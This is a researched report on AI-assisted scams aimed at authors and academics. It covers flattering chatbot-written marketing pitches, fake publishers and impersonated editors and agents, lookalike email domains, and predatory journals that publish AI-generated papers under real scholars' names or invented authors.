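The $478 came from John Cocks, a retired teacher in South Australia whose book drew on the story of his wife's grandmother, a survivor of the Armenian genocide. Klawans (2026), in *Authors are being bombarded by literary scammers*, reports that Cocks paid it to a "Mary Brown" for a trailer and reviews. According to the Guardian, he lost almost A$10,000 in six months, the largest loss publicly linked to this wave. Most other reported losses are smaller than the four-figure sums PageTurner typically took.

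Even the smaller sums are large compared with what books earn. The novelist Rob Greene (2025), in *I Set a Trap for a Book-Marketing Scammer*, says he earns a royalty of 25 to 40 cents per e-book. A $500 campaign would have to sell 1,250 to 2,000 extra e-books to pay for itself. Greene doubts that a freelancer with a Gmail account could get his book onto Pinterest boards and Goodreads lists that his publisher, with far more resources, had failed to reach.

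### Too many emails, too much alike

Greene recorded at least 51 marketing pitches between 18 October and 20 November 2025. On 3 November alone, five reached his inbox and his spam filter stopped a sixth. The senders had names like Mercy Gold and Mercy Goldcrown, and one "Dr. Sandra Maria Anderson" wrote from an email address under a different name.

The true number was probably higher. Greene estimates that the filter caught two pitches in every three, and he mentions receiving seven by the end of October and 23 more in the first three weeks of November. If those 30 were the ones that got through, the filter must have stopped about 60, for a total of around 90. The count could fall short of that because he deleted some pitches before he began keeping records and Gmail empties its spam folder after 30 days. But these figures come from one man's inbox, at a time when he had reason to pay attention,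 and a writer with no recent book might get far fewer. The South African journalist had received nothing like this after four earlier books, then had at least six approaches in the three weeks after the fifth.

One such email may delight an author, but an author who gets six in a week can see how alike they are. Strauss reproduces the openings of two emails about the same book from different "experts", and both compare it with the same title. The emails offering tipped readers were all facetious and full of emojis, and described readers who cry and throw their Kindles across the room. Strauss also notices stock phrases such as "what stood out most". Honest people use these phrases too, so they prove little, but charging per reader is a reliable sign of a scam because she knows of no other reviewers who charge that way.

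The letters are so similar because many senders give a chatbot nearly the same instructions and the same Amazon page.

Strauss believed in 2025 that the senders were undermining themselves. Nearly everyone who wrote to her had already recognised the emails as scams, often because of the praise itself or because several had come at once, and only a handful had paid. This doesn't show how often the emails succeed, since people who suspect a scam are much more likely to contact a scam watchdog than people who believe the offer. A writer who lost £120 to a false Chiswick book club mentioned it only in a comment on the blog. The senders also need very few victims. A sender who emails 10,000 authors and persuades ten of them to pay $300 each takes $3,000, and the emails cost almost nothing to send.

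The emails are also getting plainer. By August 2026 Strauss saw fewer emojis, and the latest fake literary agents barely flattered authors. They asked two short questions, whether the author had an agent and what the author was working on. Senders had also started building their own book club websites, with impressive designs and links that didn't work. A writer who learned in 2025 to distrust gushing praise could easily miss these scams. A Gmail address and a request for money where nobody honest would ask for it have been more reliable clues.

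### Whether the senders are in Nigeria

Strauss attributes the wave to operators in Nigeria, mainly because of who receives the payments. The first five writers to reach the payment stage were all told to pay Nigerians. By May 2026 she had collected payment details from many more, and every bank account belonged to a Nigerian third party. Several accounts were at Wells Fargo, which she thinks attracts the operators because of its international business services. The receipt for Cocks's payment also showed a Nigerian name, and "Charlotte Sarah" supplied a PayPal address that led to an online shop based in Nigeria.

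But a payee might be a hired intermediary, so payments alone don't show who wrote the emails. The evidence about the senders is thinner, but it also points to Nigeria. Somebody in Nigeria tried to change the phone number on an author's Amazon account. Another author's website got more visits from Nigeria whenever a batch of pitches came through its contact form. Chapman's invitation from Florida arrived at 4:32 a.m., which is 9:32 a.m. in Lagos.

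Two emails on Writer Beware, one sent by "Charlotte Sarah" in November and the other written in German by a marketer called Mia Erikson in August, have date lines set one hour ahead of Greenwich. Nigeria keeps that time all year, whereas Germany does so only in winter and Britain only in summer. But a sender can choose any time zone, and an email to Strauss from a freelancer whose profile gave his location as Ibadan, Nigeria, showed California time.

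Together, this makes it very likely that Nigerians handle most of the money and that at least some of the senders, though not necessarily all, work in Nigeria. One reader held video calls with the supposed organisers of clubs in London and Wisconsin, and one admitted to being in Sudan. *What Authors Can Do about Book Publishing Scams*, from the American Society of Journalists and Authors, quotes the Guardian's broader statement that most rogue publishing schemes operate from South Asia, the Philippines and Nigeria.

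The freelancer from Ibadan had written to complain that nobody should be publicly identified as a fraudster without proof of deceptive conduct, and that many Nigerian editors and marketers are honest. He wasn't neutral, since his own name was on an invoice for the Crazy Old Bat Society's $55 fee, but the invoice doesn't show how much he knew.

Strauss also guesses that relatively few people are behind the emails. Her best evidence is that two writers were given the same bank account. "Amanda Reynolds" told one to pay into it for marketing in July 2025, and someone posing as a Brooklyn book club gave it to the other in October. A sender offering tipped readers used the same PayPal address as "Charlotte Sarah". Strauss thinks it unlikely that so many people would independently invent such similar offers, especially for a market as small as published authors.

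The shared accounts link offers that looked unrelated, but they would look the same if one person collected money for dozens of separate senders and kept a share. Similar emails are weaker evidence of a common source than they were before chatbots, since strangers who put similar requests to the same chatbot will get similar letters. The senders could also be copying one another or sharing templates. When Strauss saw the letter with the gaps, she joked that it might have come from a "baby scammer" still learning the trade. If beginners are joining, the number of senders may be growing, but nobody outside the schemes knows even roughly how many there are.

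Police records would help settle the question, but no arrest for these emails appears to have become public by early December 2026. Individual losses are small, the victims live in several countries, and no one has identified 800 of them, as the FBI did in the PageTurner case. According to Interpol's 2026 assessment of cybercrime in Africa, which Daily Maverick cites, recorded losses rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and AI played a part in 55% of cybercrime there. Those figures cover every kind of online crime and do not separate out scams against authors.

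The companies that run the chatbots may know more. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for fraud and other misuse, but neither seems to have reported a ban for this kind of email. Strauss does not identify the chatbot that assessed the "warm" author in May. If it was a commercial service, its operator could have a record of the whole conversation, including the instructions that produced the advice about the payment link. No company would have a record if the sender ran an open model on a private computer.

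## Invented publishers and impersonated editors

Most senders of AI-written praise use a Gmail address and an invented name. Others invent a whole publisher, with a website, staff biographies and a plausible office address, or impersonate an existing one. PageTurner needed a rented mailbox, three registered companies and dozens of sales staff to do this. Today a chatbot and an image generator can produce the website text and staff profiles in an afternoon.

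### Melbourne Books and Melbourne Book Publisher

Melbourne Books is an established independent publisher run by David Tenenbaum. An unrelated business, trading as Melbourne Book Publisher, invited manuscripts through a website and a Facebook page and answered enquiries as though it were Tenenbaum's firm. Tenenbaum told it he had a book to publish and received a description of his own company in reply. Wrathall quotes the reply at length in *Melbourne Books warns writers about imposter publisher* (Books+Publishing).

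The reply came from "Marcus Hale", a publishing consultant who claimed a PhD in literature. In six years he had supposedly helped 326 authors into print and made bestsellers of more than 120 titles. If each author had one book, more than a third became bestsellers, a far higher rate than any trade publisher would expect. Hale offered a video consultation, and the business sent Tenenbaum a choice of packages, all requiring payment up front. Wrathall thought the reply looked AI-generated, and it does, though a practised salesperson could have written it.

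Some of the obvious checks would have misled a customer. The business displayed an Australian Business Number, the identifier that every registered company has, but the number belonged to Tenenbaum's firm, so anyone who looked it up would have found a genuine Melbourne publisher. The address was a shared office that could serve hundreds of businesses. Other checks were more revealing. The business advertised a score of 4.7 out of 5 on the review site Trustpilot, but its actual score was 3.7, from one glowing review. Facebook shows the countries from which people manage a page, and the business's page had five managers in Pakistan.

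Wrathall found a very similar page for "Sydney Book Publishing", with two managers in Pakistan and one in the United States. Its web registration led to a marketing agency at a private house in Pearland, Texas.

Tenenbaum published a warning and reported the imitator to Scamwatch, the reporting service of Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, hoping the Centre would get Meta to remove the Facebook page. The Centre, part of the national competition and consumer regulator, shares reports from the public with banks, phone companies and online platforms, so it is better placed to get the page taken down than to reach the people in Pakistan who run it.

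The Centre opened an investigation, according to Holloway's *AI Scams Hit Australia as New Zealand Prize Disqualifies Books*, a news summary for the Alliance of Independent Authors. Holloway was summarizing a long report in the Guardian, whose Australian reporter Kelly Burke first exposed the scheme. The Guardian connected Melbourne Book Publisher with First Page Press in the UK, Aussie Book Publisher, Oz Book Publishers and a New Zealand site, and Holloway describes the group as "seemingly related". Burke was still interviewing victims in spring 2026, according to ASJA, the American journalists' society. It is unclear what the investigation has produced since.

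### What one customer received

The New Zealand site, whose Facebook page is called Book Publishers New Zealand, is the best-documented example of what such a business delivers. Catia Batalha, an Auckland writer, wanted to deal only with locals after struggling with a British company. The site called itself one of the country's top publishers and gave an Auckland phone number and a Wellington address. An employee named Sophie emailed that she was "currently based in Auckland". Batalha paid NZ$8,107 for an e-book, an audiobook, a cover, a trailer, a website and three months of marketing. The Spinoff's *Disappointed authors, dead-end addresses and the .co.nz book publishing website* reports what happened next.

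The cover designs disappointed her, and when she asked for alternatives, she got much the same designs with a different photograph. The mock-up of her website had a badge announcing "over's million of copies sold", although this was her first book. The trailer had a robotic voice and captions that did not match the pictures. The company never published the book, but it displayed the cover on its site among its recent successes, alongside *The Secret Garden* by Frances Hodgson Burnett, who died in 1924.

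The Spinoff's reporter found an art gallery and yoga studio at the Wellington address, which had been there for five years and had nothing to do with publishing. The company called the address "an administrative listing", changed it twice in three weeks and then removed it. It admitted that it had no staff in New Zealand and described itself as a UK-registered publisher. It said its customer reviews were genuine, apart from a few "placeholder names" in earlier versions of the site. Twelve other New Zealand websites used the same phone number, including sellers of essays, CVs and iron-on patches. One web company in Pakistan managed all thirteen sites, and its chief executive had registered the publishing site in 2023 with a London address.

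Batalha and two other customers suspected that AI had made the work they received. The company denied it and said that editors, designers and illustrators did everything. The evidence is mixed. Ordinary text-to-speech software can produce a robotic voice-over, and no current chatbot is likely to write "over's million of copies". A business with one phone number for thirteen trades can also build a cheap website from a template. The false address, the reviews and the local phone number did more to persuade customers than anything AI is known to have contributed.

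Batalha tried several ways to get her money back and failed. The company told The Spinoff that it disputed her complaints and considered the matter closed. Another writer grew suspicious when an invoice arrived without a New Zealand tax number. He told the company that he was unwell and needed to delay, and got a refund because nobody had started on his book.

### Staff who do not exist

According to Holloway, the Melbourne group used AI-generated profiles of its supposed employees. ASJA says such profiles typically show attractive people of about thirty with easily pronounced Anglo-Saxon names. Holloway also presumes that the operators used AI video and voice to animate these figures when they talked to customers, which is the least certain part of the account.

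A smaller case has firmer evidence. A children's author wrote in a comment on Writer Beware that an editor in a Facebook group had offered to review new writers' manuscripts, then charged $100 for a deeper edit. The author judged that AI had done the edit, and the editor did not answer further emails. Victoria Strauss found that the portrait on the editor's website had metadata identifying it as a ChatGPT image dated 28 December 2025. The web address dated from January 2026, though the site implied a longer history.

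Older methods remain in use. BestSolution Publishing, which has approached many writers, fills its staff page with stolen or stock photographs, and some of the names do not match the sex of the person pictured. A reverse image search can reveal a stolen photograph by finding other copies online. A generated face has no earlier copies, so the search returns nothing, as it does for many honest people with no public profile.

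ASJA advises authors to insist on a video call, because almost all scammers will avoid one. Insisting is still worthwhile, but Melbourne Book Publisher offered a call without being asked. A voice call is weak evidence that an agent is real. One writer spoke and corresponded with a fake literary agent for three weeks and became suspicious only when the agent asked for $1,500 for editing.

### The fake editor, the fake agent and the book doctor

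Impersonating a famous publisher takes almost no work compared with inventing one. By March 2026, writers were forwarding Strauss many emails from supposed editors at HarperCollins, Macmillan, Bloomsbury, Hachette and Penguin Random House. Each email opened with the kind of tailored praise for the recipient's book that chatbots have made routine, then asked about current projects and whether the writer had an agent. Writer Beware's *Watch out for this scam impersonating editors at major publishing houses* (2026) shows several of these emails side by side, and they share whole sentences.

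The editor does not ask for money but refers the writer to an agent, as in the scam that borrows famous novelists' names. The agent asks for the manuscript and a query letter (a writer's short pitch to an agent), and the writer is then sent to a specialist who quotes a price. The referrals are clever because paying the fee seems necessary to get a deal that a major publisher has already hinted at.

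Strauss tested the chain under her own name, with links to Writer Beware in her signature. On 10 March she pitched a 593,750-word fantasy novel with the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad* to "Leslie James", an agent recommended by a false HarperCollins editor. The agent objected only to the format of the letter and referred her to "Allie Oosta, Book Curator Doctor", who two days later offered to rewrite it for $700. Another false agent turned Strauss down, claiming to be closed to submissions, which made her wonder whether a person was reading the emails after all.

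Other writers reported prices of $1,000 for "book refinement" and $690 to $2,100 for packages from someone called "Faith Beauty". By June the senders were using the names of real agents instead of invented ones, and the specialists were offering to edit entire manuscripts. Several people had paid. The scheme had also spread to smaller publishers such as Black Lawrence Press.

The person posing as Simon & Schuster in February was much cruder. In Writer Beware's *Not Simon & Schuster* (2026), Strauss describes answering a mass email with a rhyming synopsis and a biography that mentioned knitting sweaters for gerbils. Within hours she received an offer with a $500,000 advance and a long publishing plan covering editing schedules, comparable titles and film potential. Strauss had given the book's length as 593,750 words, but the plan listed it as 93,750, so either the chatbot or its user had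 dropped a digit.

The same day, the sender asked Strauss how she would like to pay. She replied that traditional publishers don't charge authors. The sender insisted for several emails that an "investment" of $200 to $500 was normal for Simon & Schuster, then conceded the point and said the money was for independent publishing. The price list ran from $1,500 to $15,000. The sender had stopped mentioning the advance but never withdrew it.

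### How the addresses imitate a publisher's

The part of an email address after the @ sign, called the domain, usually shows which organisation controls the account. Anyone can register an unused domain for a few dollars and send mail from it. Writer Beware's *The first clue to an email scam may be the address* (2026) collects dozens of real examples, which fall into a few patterns:

| Method | Example |
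|---|---|
| Publisher's name on a free account | "macmillan" at Gmail |
| Extra word in the domain | "thepenguinrandomhouse" |
| Small misspelling | "penguinrandomshouse", "skyhorsepublishiing" |
| Editor's name as the domain | "harpercollins" at "rosemary-brosnan" |

The last pattern reverses the normal order, in which an employee's name comes before the @ sign and the company's after it. The domain for another editor, Alessandra Balzer, was three days old when a writer received an email from it.

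How plausible a domain looks is a poor guide to whether it is genuine. Hachette's American staff write from "hbgusa", which looks less like Hachette than the false "hachettebookgroup" does. Authors therefore need to compare the sender's domain, letter by letter, with the one on the publisher's own website. One reader reported a fake editor writing from what looked like the real Tin House domain. Strauss asked to see that email. The sender may have forged the visible address, so writing separately to the publisher is safer still.

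Canongate's notice *Writers* recommends this and gives a general enquiries address for it. The Scottish publisher says its editors write only from its own domain and that several targeted writers contact it every day. At Penguin Random House, Stamper-Halpin (2026) reports a significant rise in large-scale scams that use its editors' names to seek personal information and manuscripts as well as money.

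### A near miss

In *A Narrow Escape From an Impersonation Scam*, the novelist Denise Beck-Clark recounts how, after losing several thousand dollars to an earlier scam, she retrieved an email from her spam folder signed by "Anna Michels" of BestSolution Publishing. The real Anna Michels is a senior editor at the American publisher Sourcebooks. The supposed editor recommended the prominent agent Eric Simonoff. Beck-Clark searched for him, found photographs and a list of clients whose books she had read, and wrote at once. The information she found about Simonoff was accurate, but it could not show whether he was the person she was writing to.

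She told both correspondents at the start that she would not pay for anything. "Simonoff" listed the strengths of her novel, then its weaknesses, and said that competition was now so fierce that a professional editor had to work on a book before publishers saw it. When she objected that publishers do their own editing, he replied that they used to.

After about ten days, several clues together made Beck-Clark suspicious. Both correspondents used AOL addresses. "Michels" had promised that she would be copied into every email, but only Beck-Clark was doing the copying. When Beck-Clark told a friend how literate the emails were, the friend replied, "That's AI." Finally "Michels" wrote again, pressing her to hire the editor. Beck-Clark replied with free ways to improve the book and never heard from either of them again. Her initial refusal to pay had not deterred them, but it kept her from losing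 money while she made up her mind.

Other writers found out later in the process. Chesler was drawn in by a fake editor and a fake agent in late April, almost a month after Strauss had published a full description of the scheme, which Chesler found only afterwards. One writer had already told friends the good news and had to correct the story. Another had asked a friend for a referral to a real agent and had to write to that agent to apologise.

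### What the list of impersonated names measures

Writer Beware (2024) publishes a running list of companies and people whose names scammers have used. It now covers more than 90 literary agencies and agents and more than 100 English-language publishers and imprints, including 18 names under HarperCollins. Writer Beware reported in August 2026 that Strauss was adding to the list daily, and on some days several times.

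Strauss asks writers to forward the email before she adds a name, so an entry is normally based on an email she has seen. One email is enough, and later emails under the same name don't add entries. The list's length therefore reflects how many different names scammers have used and writers have reported to one blog, Writer Beware. The list would grow if scammers switched names more often without sending more email, or if more writers heard of the blog. It also includes sales aliases from the older Philippine schemes and an agency that no longer exists. It doesn't show how many people received the emails, replied or paid.

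Reports of the editor scam give a better, though still rough, idea of how common it is. Strauss received nearly 200 in the three months to 26 June 2026, and was getting two or three a day by the end. She is certain that these are a fraction of the total, and most again came from people who already suspected a scam.

### Cheaper fronts, familiar fees

Fake publishers predate chatbots. Writer Beware's *Scammers Impersonating Major Publishing Houses* describes an author who received a fake offer from "Michael Smith" of HarperCollins in 2020, after paying more than $8,000 at the urging of a fake agent. The 2026 scheme still uses a fake agent, an impersonated publisher and a promise that one more payment will lead to a contract.

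AI has mainly cut the time scammers need to look plausible. The fake Simon & Schuster wrote its publishing plan within hours, and the book doctor answered Strauss within an hour. Kathryn Goldman, an American intellectual property lawyer quoted by ASJA, says it is now easy to create websites, people and videos. ASJA also reports that the website Writers Weekly identified as many as 2,500 scam publishers in 2025. That figure counts names, and a single operator can have many, as the thirteen New Zealand sites with one phone number show.

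Some bills may be smaller because a front is now cheaper to set up. A sender who spends a few minutes on each victim can make a good living from $700 edits. But Batalha's $8,107 and the $15,000 package are well within the range that vanity presses charged before chatbots existed.

As with the book-club offers, the senders usually ask for a transfer to a third party, but they use Lead Bank and sometimes Regions Bank as well as Wells Fargo. Some send an invoice that omits the provider's name. Strauss is also seeing more requests for payment through Coachli, a platform for African freelancers, but knows of nothing fraudulent about the platform itself. When Beck-Clark tried to recover the money she had lost earlier, her bank classed the loss as a failure to deliver services, not as fraud.

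Strauss reports the accounts to the banks, which send a form reply and never tell her the outcome. But the day after one report, the scammer wrote that he was having "temporary trouble" and needed her to pay another way. She calls the effort whack-a-mole. Still, a working American bank account is harder to replace than an invented editor's name.

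## Journals filled with AI papers under real professors' names

In September 2024 a colleague asked Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, to summarise an article published under his name, "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age", for an MBA newsletter. The colleague had found it through Google Scholar, but Spinellis had never seen it. The Global International Journal of Innovative Research (GIJIR) had published it in December 2023 with his name, his university and a valid DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each paper.

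GIJIR published a paper under the name of Spinellis, a real scholar who did not write it. This practice is called false authorship, and it uses a scholar's name in public, whereas scammers who pose as editors use one in private emails. Spinellis downloaded the whole journal to find out how far the practice went. His study, *False authorship* (Spinellis, 2025), covers only GIJIR but examines it far more closely than later news reports examined the journals they covered.

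### How Spinellis identified the AI papers

The article under his name read like a chatbot's work. It was formulaic, used "delve" three times and claimed empirical evidence that it never presented. Its reference list contained real and influential works, but the text didn't cite any of them. The missing citations gave Spinellis a way to search the rest of the journal, because a program can count citations. GIJIR's style puts the cited author or year in brackets, so an article with few brackets before its reference list probably cites very little.

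On 10 and 11 September 2024 Spinellis collected all 220 articles on the site, with the authors' affiliations and email addresses, and ranked them by the number of brackets in each. He read 63 articles from the top and bottom of the ranking, looking for stock phrasing and for missing data, tables and figures. He also ran some of them through Turnitin, a program universities use to check students' essays, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

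| Group | Articles read | Spinellis's judgement | Turnitin's AI score for a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest citations | 53 | At least 48 probably mostly AI; five with signs of human involvement | 82% to 100% |
| Most citations | 10 | All apparently written by people | Under 20% |

The bracket count, the reading and the software agree, so it is hard to doubt that AI wrote most of the first group. But the three checks are not fully independent, since Spinellis chose the articles by their rank and then judged them himself, and Turnitin does not disclose how it reaches its scores. Spinellis did not read the 157 articles in the middle, so the study can't give the journal's share of AI papers. If his judgement is right, the share is at least 48 in 220, or 22%, and could be much higher.

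### False, bought and genuine papers

Spinellis sorts the journal's papers by whether AI wrote the text and whether the named author really published it. In *Identity Theft in Academia*, a news article in a medical journal, Dominy (2026) labels the resulting groups false, bought and genuine.

The false papers carried the names of professors at universities such as Texas A&M, Berkeley and Penn State. The contact addresses listed were wrong or on Gmail, probably to keep readers' questions from reaching the real professors. Two of the supposed authors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died several years before the papers came out. All appear to have been tenured professors, with no reason to publish obvious rubbish.

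AI also wrote the bought papers, but most of these had working email addresses, which suggests that the named authors knew about them. Many of these authors seem to be Indonesian. Of the journal's 220 contact addresses, 78 end in Indonesia's academic domain and another 113 are on Gmail. One author told Spinellis that the editors may be publishing ready-made articles and then asking people to appear as the corresponding author. Other authors may have asked a chatbot for an article and paid the ordinary fee, so the study can't show that any one paper was bought. A market in authorship certainly exists, though, and *BuyTheBy* (2026) collects 18,710 advertisements from paper mills.

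The genuine papers are ordinary human work by people who did not know about the journal's practices or did not care.

Spinellis's figures don't support Dominy's claim that false papers are the predominant group and genuine ones the minority. Spinellis found false names only among the first 52 papers, and some of those had Indonesian authors of the second kind, so false papers make up less than a quarter of the journal. He did not count the genuine ones.

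### Why a journal would print papers that nobody submitted

The first five articles that GIJIR published all had false authors. The last paper with false authors appeared in the first issue of the second volume, and none of the 168 papers the journal published afterward had them. One would expect this pattern if the publisher used professors' names to fill an empty journal until real authors submitted work.

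GIJIR charges $500 per paper. Spinellis got a 1,900-word article, about as long as the one under his name, by giving ChatGPT two prompts totalling 67 words. A subscription cost $20 a month, so one author's fee would pay for more than two years. If the later 168 papers all brought in the full fee, the journal took $84,000, though nobody outside it knows how many did.

Spinellis offers this motive as a hypothesis. The journal's DOI records lead to Yayasan Banu Samsudin, an organisation in Lombok, Indonesia, that has ten other titles, but nobody there has explained the papers. Reese Richardson, a researcher at Northwestern University who tracks predatory publishers, told Dominy that such journals take on scientists' identities "to confer legitimacy on themselves". None of these investigations quotes an author who paid a journal because a famous name had reassured them. The closest evidence is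 that Niels, the Utrecht postgraduate who went to the predatory conference NeuroTalk in Budapest, gained confidence from the Groningen researchers on its programme.

Publishers were using academics' names without permission before they had chatbots. In 2021, the Canadian exercise physiologist Jamie Burr found an article he hadn't written under his name in a blood-disorders journal. Times Higher Education's *Identity theft victims back legal action against journals* describes Prime Scholars, a publisher with 56 journals that listed eminent scientists as editors, apparently to attract fee-paying authors from developing countries. The papers it attributed to scholars were about a page long, and a language-scraping algorithm probably wrote them, according to Inside Higher Ed. Other journals stole whole papers and changed the authors' names. A chatbot can write a full-length article on a professor's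 own subject, and plagiarism software will not flag it because the text is new.

A scholar who finds such a paper may have trouble getting it removed. After Spinellis discussed the article on X and wrote to the journal's other authors, GIJIR's website disappeared. It later came back without the article under his name but with the other false papers. At least eight of the journal's articles have been cited, and one of the AI-written ones is cited in conference proceedings published by Springer Nature. When Spinellis searched Google Scholar for his surname and "business", the false paper was the first result. His colleagues knew his work well enough not to be misled, but he worries about young academics applying to universities where nobody knows their work.

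### Eric Topol, Alan Said and the journals of 2026

In April 2026 the American cardiologist Eric Topol discovered he was listed as the first author of a paper on AI in digital health, and told his followers on X that it was fraudulent. The journal's website stopped loading that evening, according to *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others*, a report by Retraction Watch, which covers withdrawn papers and research misconduct. Five of the six listed authors had never seen the paper, and the reporters could not trace the sixth, "A. B. Martin" of Imperial College London. Several of the real researchers' initials were wrong.

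The publisher, Ellinger Publishing Media, claimed to be British but did not appear in the UK's company register. Its address was a shared office in London. Its homepage resembled Springer Nature's, and its web address, e-pubmed.co.uk, included the name of PubMed, the American database that OMICS had also claimed. The paper was in the journal's first volume, as the earliest false papers at GIJIR were. But Retraction Watch does not mention a fee or a paying author at Ellinger, so the idea that the paper was meant as advertising rests on this similarity to GIJIR. Effy Vayena, one of the five, thought that well-known names would make people more likely to read the paper and cite it.

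Topol's warning also hurt two other victims of impersonation, Zarnie Khadjesari of the University of East Anglia and the Italian researcher Angelo Rossi-Mori. In his post, quoted in Telecare Aware's *Even famous doctors have their identity stolen*, he named them among the journal's supposed editors and said that the editors should be reported. Topol has more than a million followers, and Khadjesari had to defend herself on social media. She described the experience to Dominy as "exhausting and emotional".

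The journal's false appearance also misled Google's Gemini. When Telecare Aware asked about it, the chatbot described Ellinger as an independent academic publisher of open-access journals. In response to a differently worded question, it called Ellinger a vanity press for books.

In May NBC News reported on a network of fake journals that had published more than a hundred AI-generated papers, some under the names of professors at leading universities. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, groups that network with the Topol case and another that came to light in November.

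The November case began when Google Scholar notified Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, of a new paper under his name in the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation*. He had not written it, but the title was plausible because the paper was loosely related to his research on AI and sustainability. Seher Asaf investigated the case for Times Higher Education in *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* (2026), which the American site Inside Higher Ed later republished.

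Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address and was told that the article was gone. It was still online under somebody else's name. Two days later the name had changed again, so the same paper had appeared under three names. An innocent mix-up is very unlikely, because somebody reacted to the complaint by replacing the name and keeping the text. Asaf does not say who the new authors were. They may have been other unsuspecting scholars whose names the journal was using to advertise itself, or customers who had bought a ready-made paper. The screenshots fit either explanation.

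Said then found two sister journals with similar graphics and the same editor-in-chief and board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of prominent academics, including the Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning and the Berkeley professors Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell. Several of the academics listed in the journals confirmed that they had not written the articles or agreed to appear. One was Jure Leskovec of Stanford, who learned of the paper under his name from the reporter's email. Kanakaraju Manupati, a postdoctoral researcher in Virginia, was also surprised to find himself on the editorial board, 机器之心 reports. The editor-in-chief was a "Denish Brown", reachable through a WhatsApp number with an American area code.

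All three web addresses dated from 2026, but the sites had archives that supposedly went back several years. The evidence of a commercial purpose is stronger here than in Topol's case because the journals advertised their prices. Two charged $200 for a paper by five or more authors from outside India. The third charged $80 for up to four authors but only $10 for five or more. At $10 a paper, the business needs a great many authors, but it has almost no costs. The journals did not answer the magazine's questions, so the number of people who paid is unknown.

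Manning wrote on X that he had already seen two other false papers under his name, in journals other than the three. One journal had nearly the same title as a leading computer vision journal. The other was supposedly a journal of clinical medicine, far from his work on language. He accepted the magazine's explanation that the journals used famous names to attract paying doctoral students, and added that this might even work. He mainly asked for Google Scholar to stop indexing such journals.

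These cases came to light because someone learned of the papers from a notification, a colleague or a reporter and was willing to complain publicly. Less famous victims may never find out, and nobody has counted the falsely attributed papers. The mathematician Ilka Agricola, in FQxI's *Beating Back Fraud in Mathematics*, estimates that nonsensical, fake and AI-generated papers in predatory journals now outnumber serious research papers in mathematics. Most of the papers in her estimate probably carry the names of people who wanted them published.

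### When the motive is less clear

Maryam Farhang, a psychologist at the Universidad de Las Américas in Chile, found a paper about technology and autism on her Google Scholar profile. It had appeared in May 2025 in a new journal run by Swami Vivekananda University in India, and two of its references still had placeholders such as "insert pages". An editor apologised and told her that the journal had used her name by mistake, and the journal removed the paper. In the comments on Retraction Watch's *Researcher ‘honestly shocked’ to discover name on paper, editor claims misunderstanding* (2026), one reader thought that adding a false author to a paper in such an obscure journal gained nothing, and another replied that the journal's obscurity was why it needed a respectable name. A third found close similarities between the paper and a 2018 book chapter. The journal's explanation is hard to accept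 because Farhang's university affiliation appeared alongside her name, but there is no evidence of who added them.

Impersonators sometimes target reputable journals, where the motive can't be to attract customers. Somebody submitted a paper to *Results in Engineering*, an Elsevier journal, under the name of Mohamed Shaaban, an electrical engineer in Taiwan. After it was published, a person using another researcher's name emailed Shaaban's university, a government ministry and his former employers, accusing him of plagiarism. Shaaban believes that the whole thing was a plot to ruin his reputation, and the emails make that plausible. His university confirmed that he had not submitted the paper, and the journal retracted it. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’*, he wants Elsevier to find out who paid the article processing charge and fears that the retraction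 will follow him. Elsevier's general policy is to leave an author's name on a published article even if somebody added it without consent.

### Authors who do not exist

Some fake papers have authors whom a chatbot invented. Models asked to make up a scientist tend to reuse a few names. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), of Samsung's AI centre in Warsaw, asked each of about 20 models for a fictional expert 30 times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, gave the name "Elena Vasquez" in about two-thirds of its answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave "Aris Thorne" in 93%. When asked for a pair of scientists, Sonnet 4 put Vasquez together with "Marcus Chen" 23% of the time.

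The name Vasquez appears far less often in later Claude models, and in only 6% of answers from Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed it deliberately, but the decline alone doesn't show the cause.

The search for these names led to Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with an account can upload a paper and get a DOI. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles they had seen on papers by invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They found 1,661 records and set aside six that were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were attributed to journals that have no entry in Crossref, the main DOI registry for scholarly journals. The uploaders had given publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but registration timestamps show that 99% were uploaded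 in March and April 2026, at about 27 a day, almost certainly by a program.

Researchers often add their earlier papers to Zenodo, so an old date on a new upload is not suspicious in itself. But these records had no link to an earlier published version, and the most frequent author had a name that a 2025 model tends to produce. Websites with the two journal titles exist and publish PDFs. One gives a genuine Chinese journal's serial number as its own, so it looks like a hijacked journal, a fake website that takes a real journal's name and identifiers to collect its authors' fees. The DOIs on the two websites don't work, but Zenodo's do, and Brzozowski and Chung infer that someone moved to Zenodo for that reason.

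Elena Vasquez's name is on 77 of the 1,655 papers, fewer than 5%. "Liam Chen", which is not one of the models' usual inventions, is on 74. Brzozowski and Chung emphasize that Vasquez was the most common name in a collection they had gathered without searching for her. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because they chose the journal titles after seeing them on papers by invented authors. They describe all 1,655 papers as the work of invented authors, but concede that some of the names could belong to real researchers. Their strongest evidence is the false journals and dates. Their monthly totals, 991 for March and 666 for April, add up to two more than the whole set, an error too small to matter.

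An invented professor has no reputation to borrow, so the usual explanation for false authorship doesn't apply here. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* suggests another. Researchers found rewritten copies of real articles on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, under the names of people who do not exist. One of the researchers, Baltes, concluded from the references that the aim was to raise citation counts. The Zenodo papers also cite real work, but Brzozowski and Chung do not identify anyone who benefits. The search engine Semantic Scholar had not indexed any of the 1,655 papers as of May 2026, so a scheme to raise citations there would not yet have worked.

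*The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) also reports that Research Gold, a company that promised medical research by humans, named Elena Vasquez as its founder. The company removed her from its site after an earlier article by Maiberg exposed its work as AI-generated. Brzozowski told Maiberg that people may soon be unable to tell from the names which model wrote a text, because companies train new models on web pages that already contain them.

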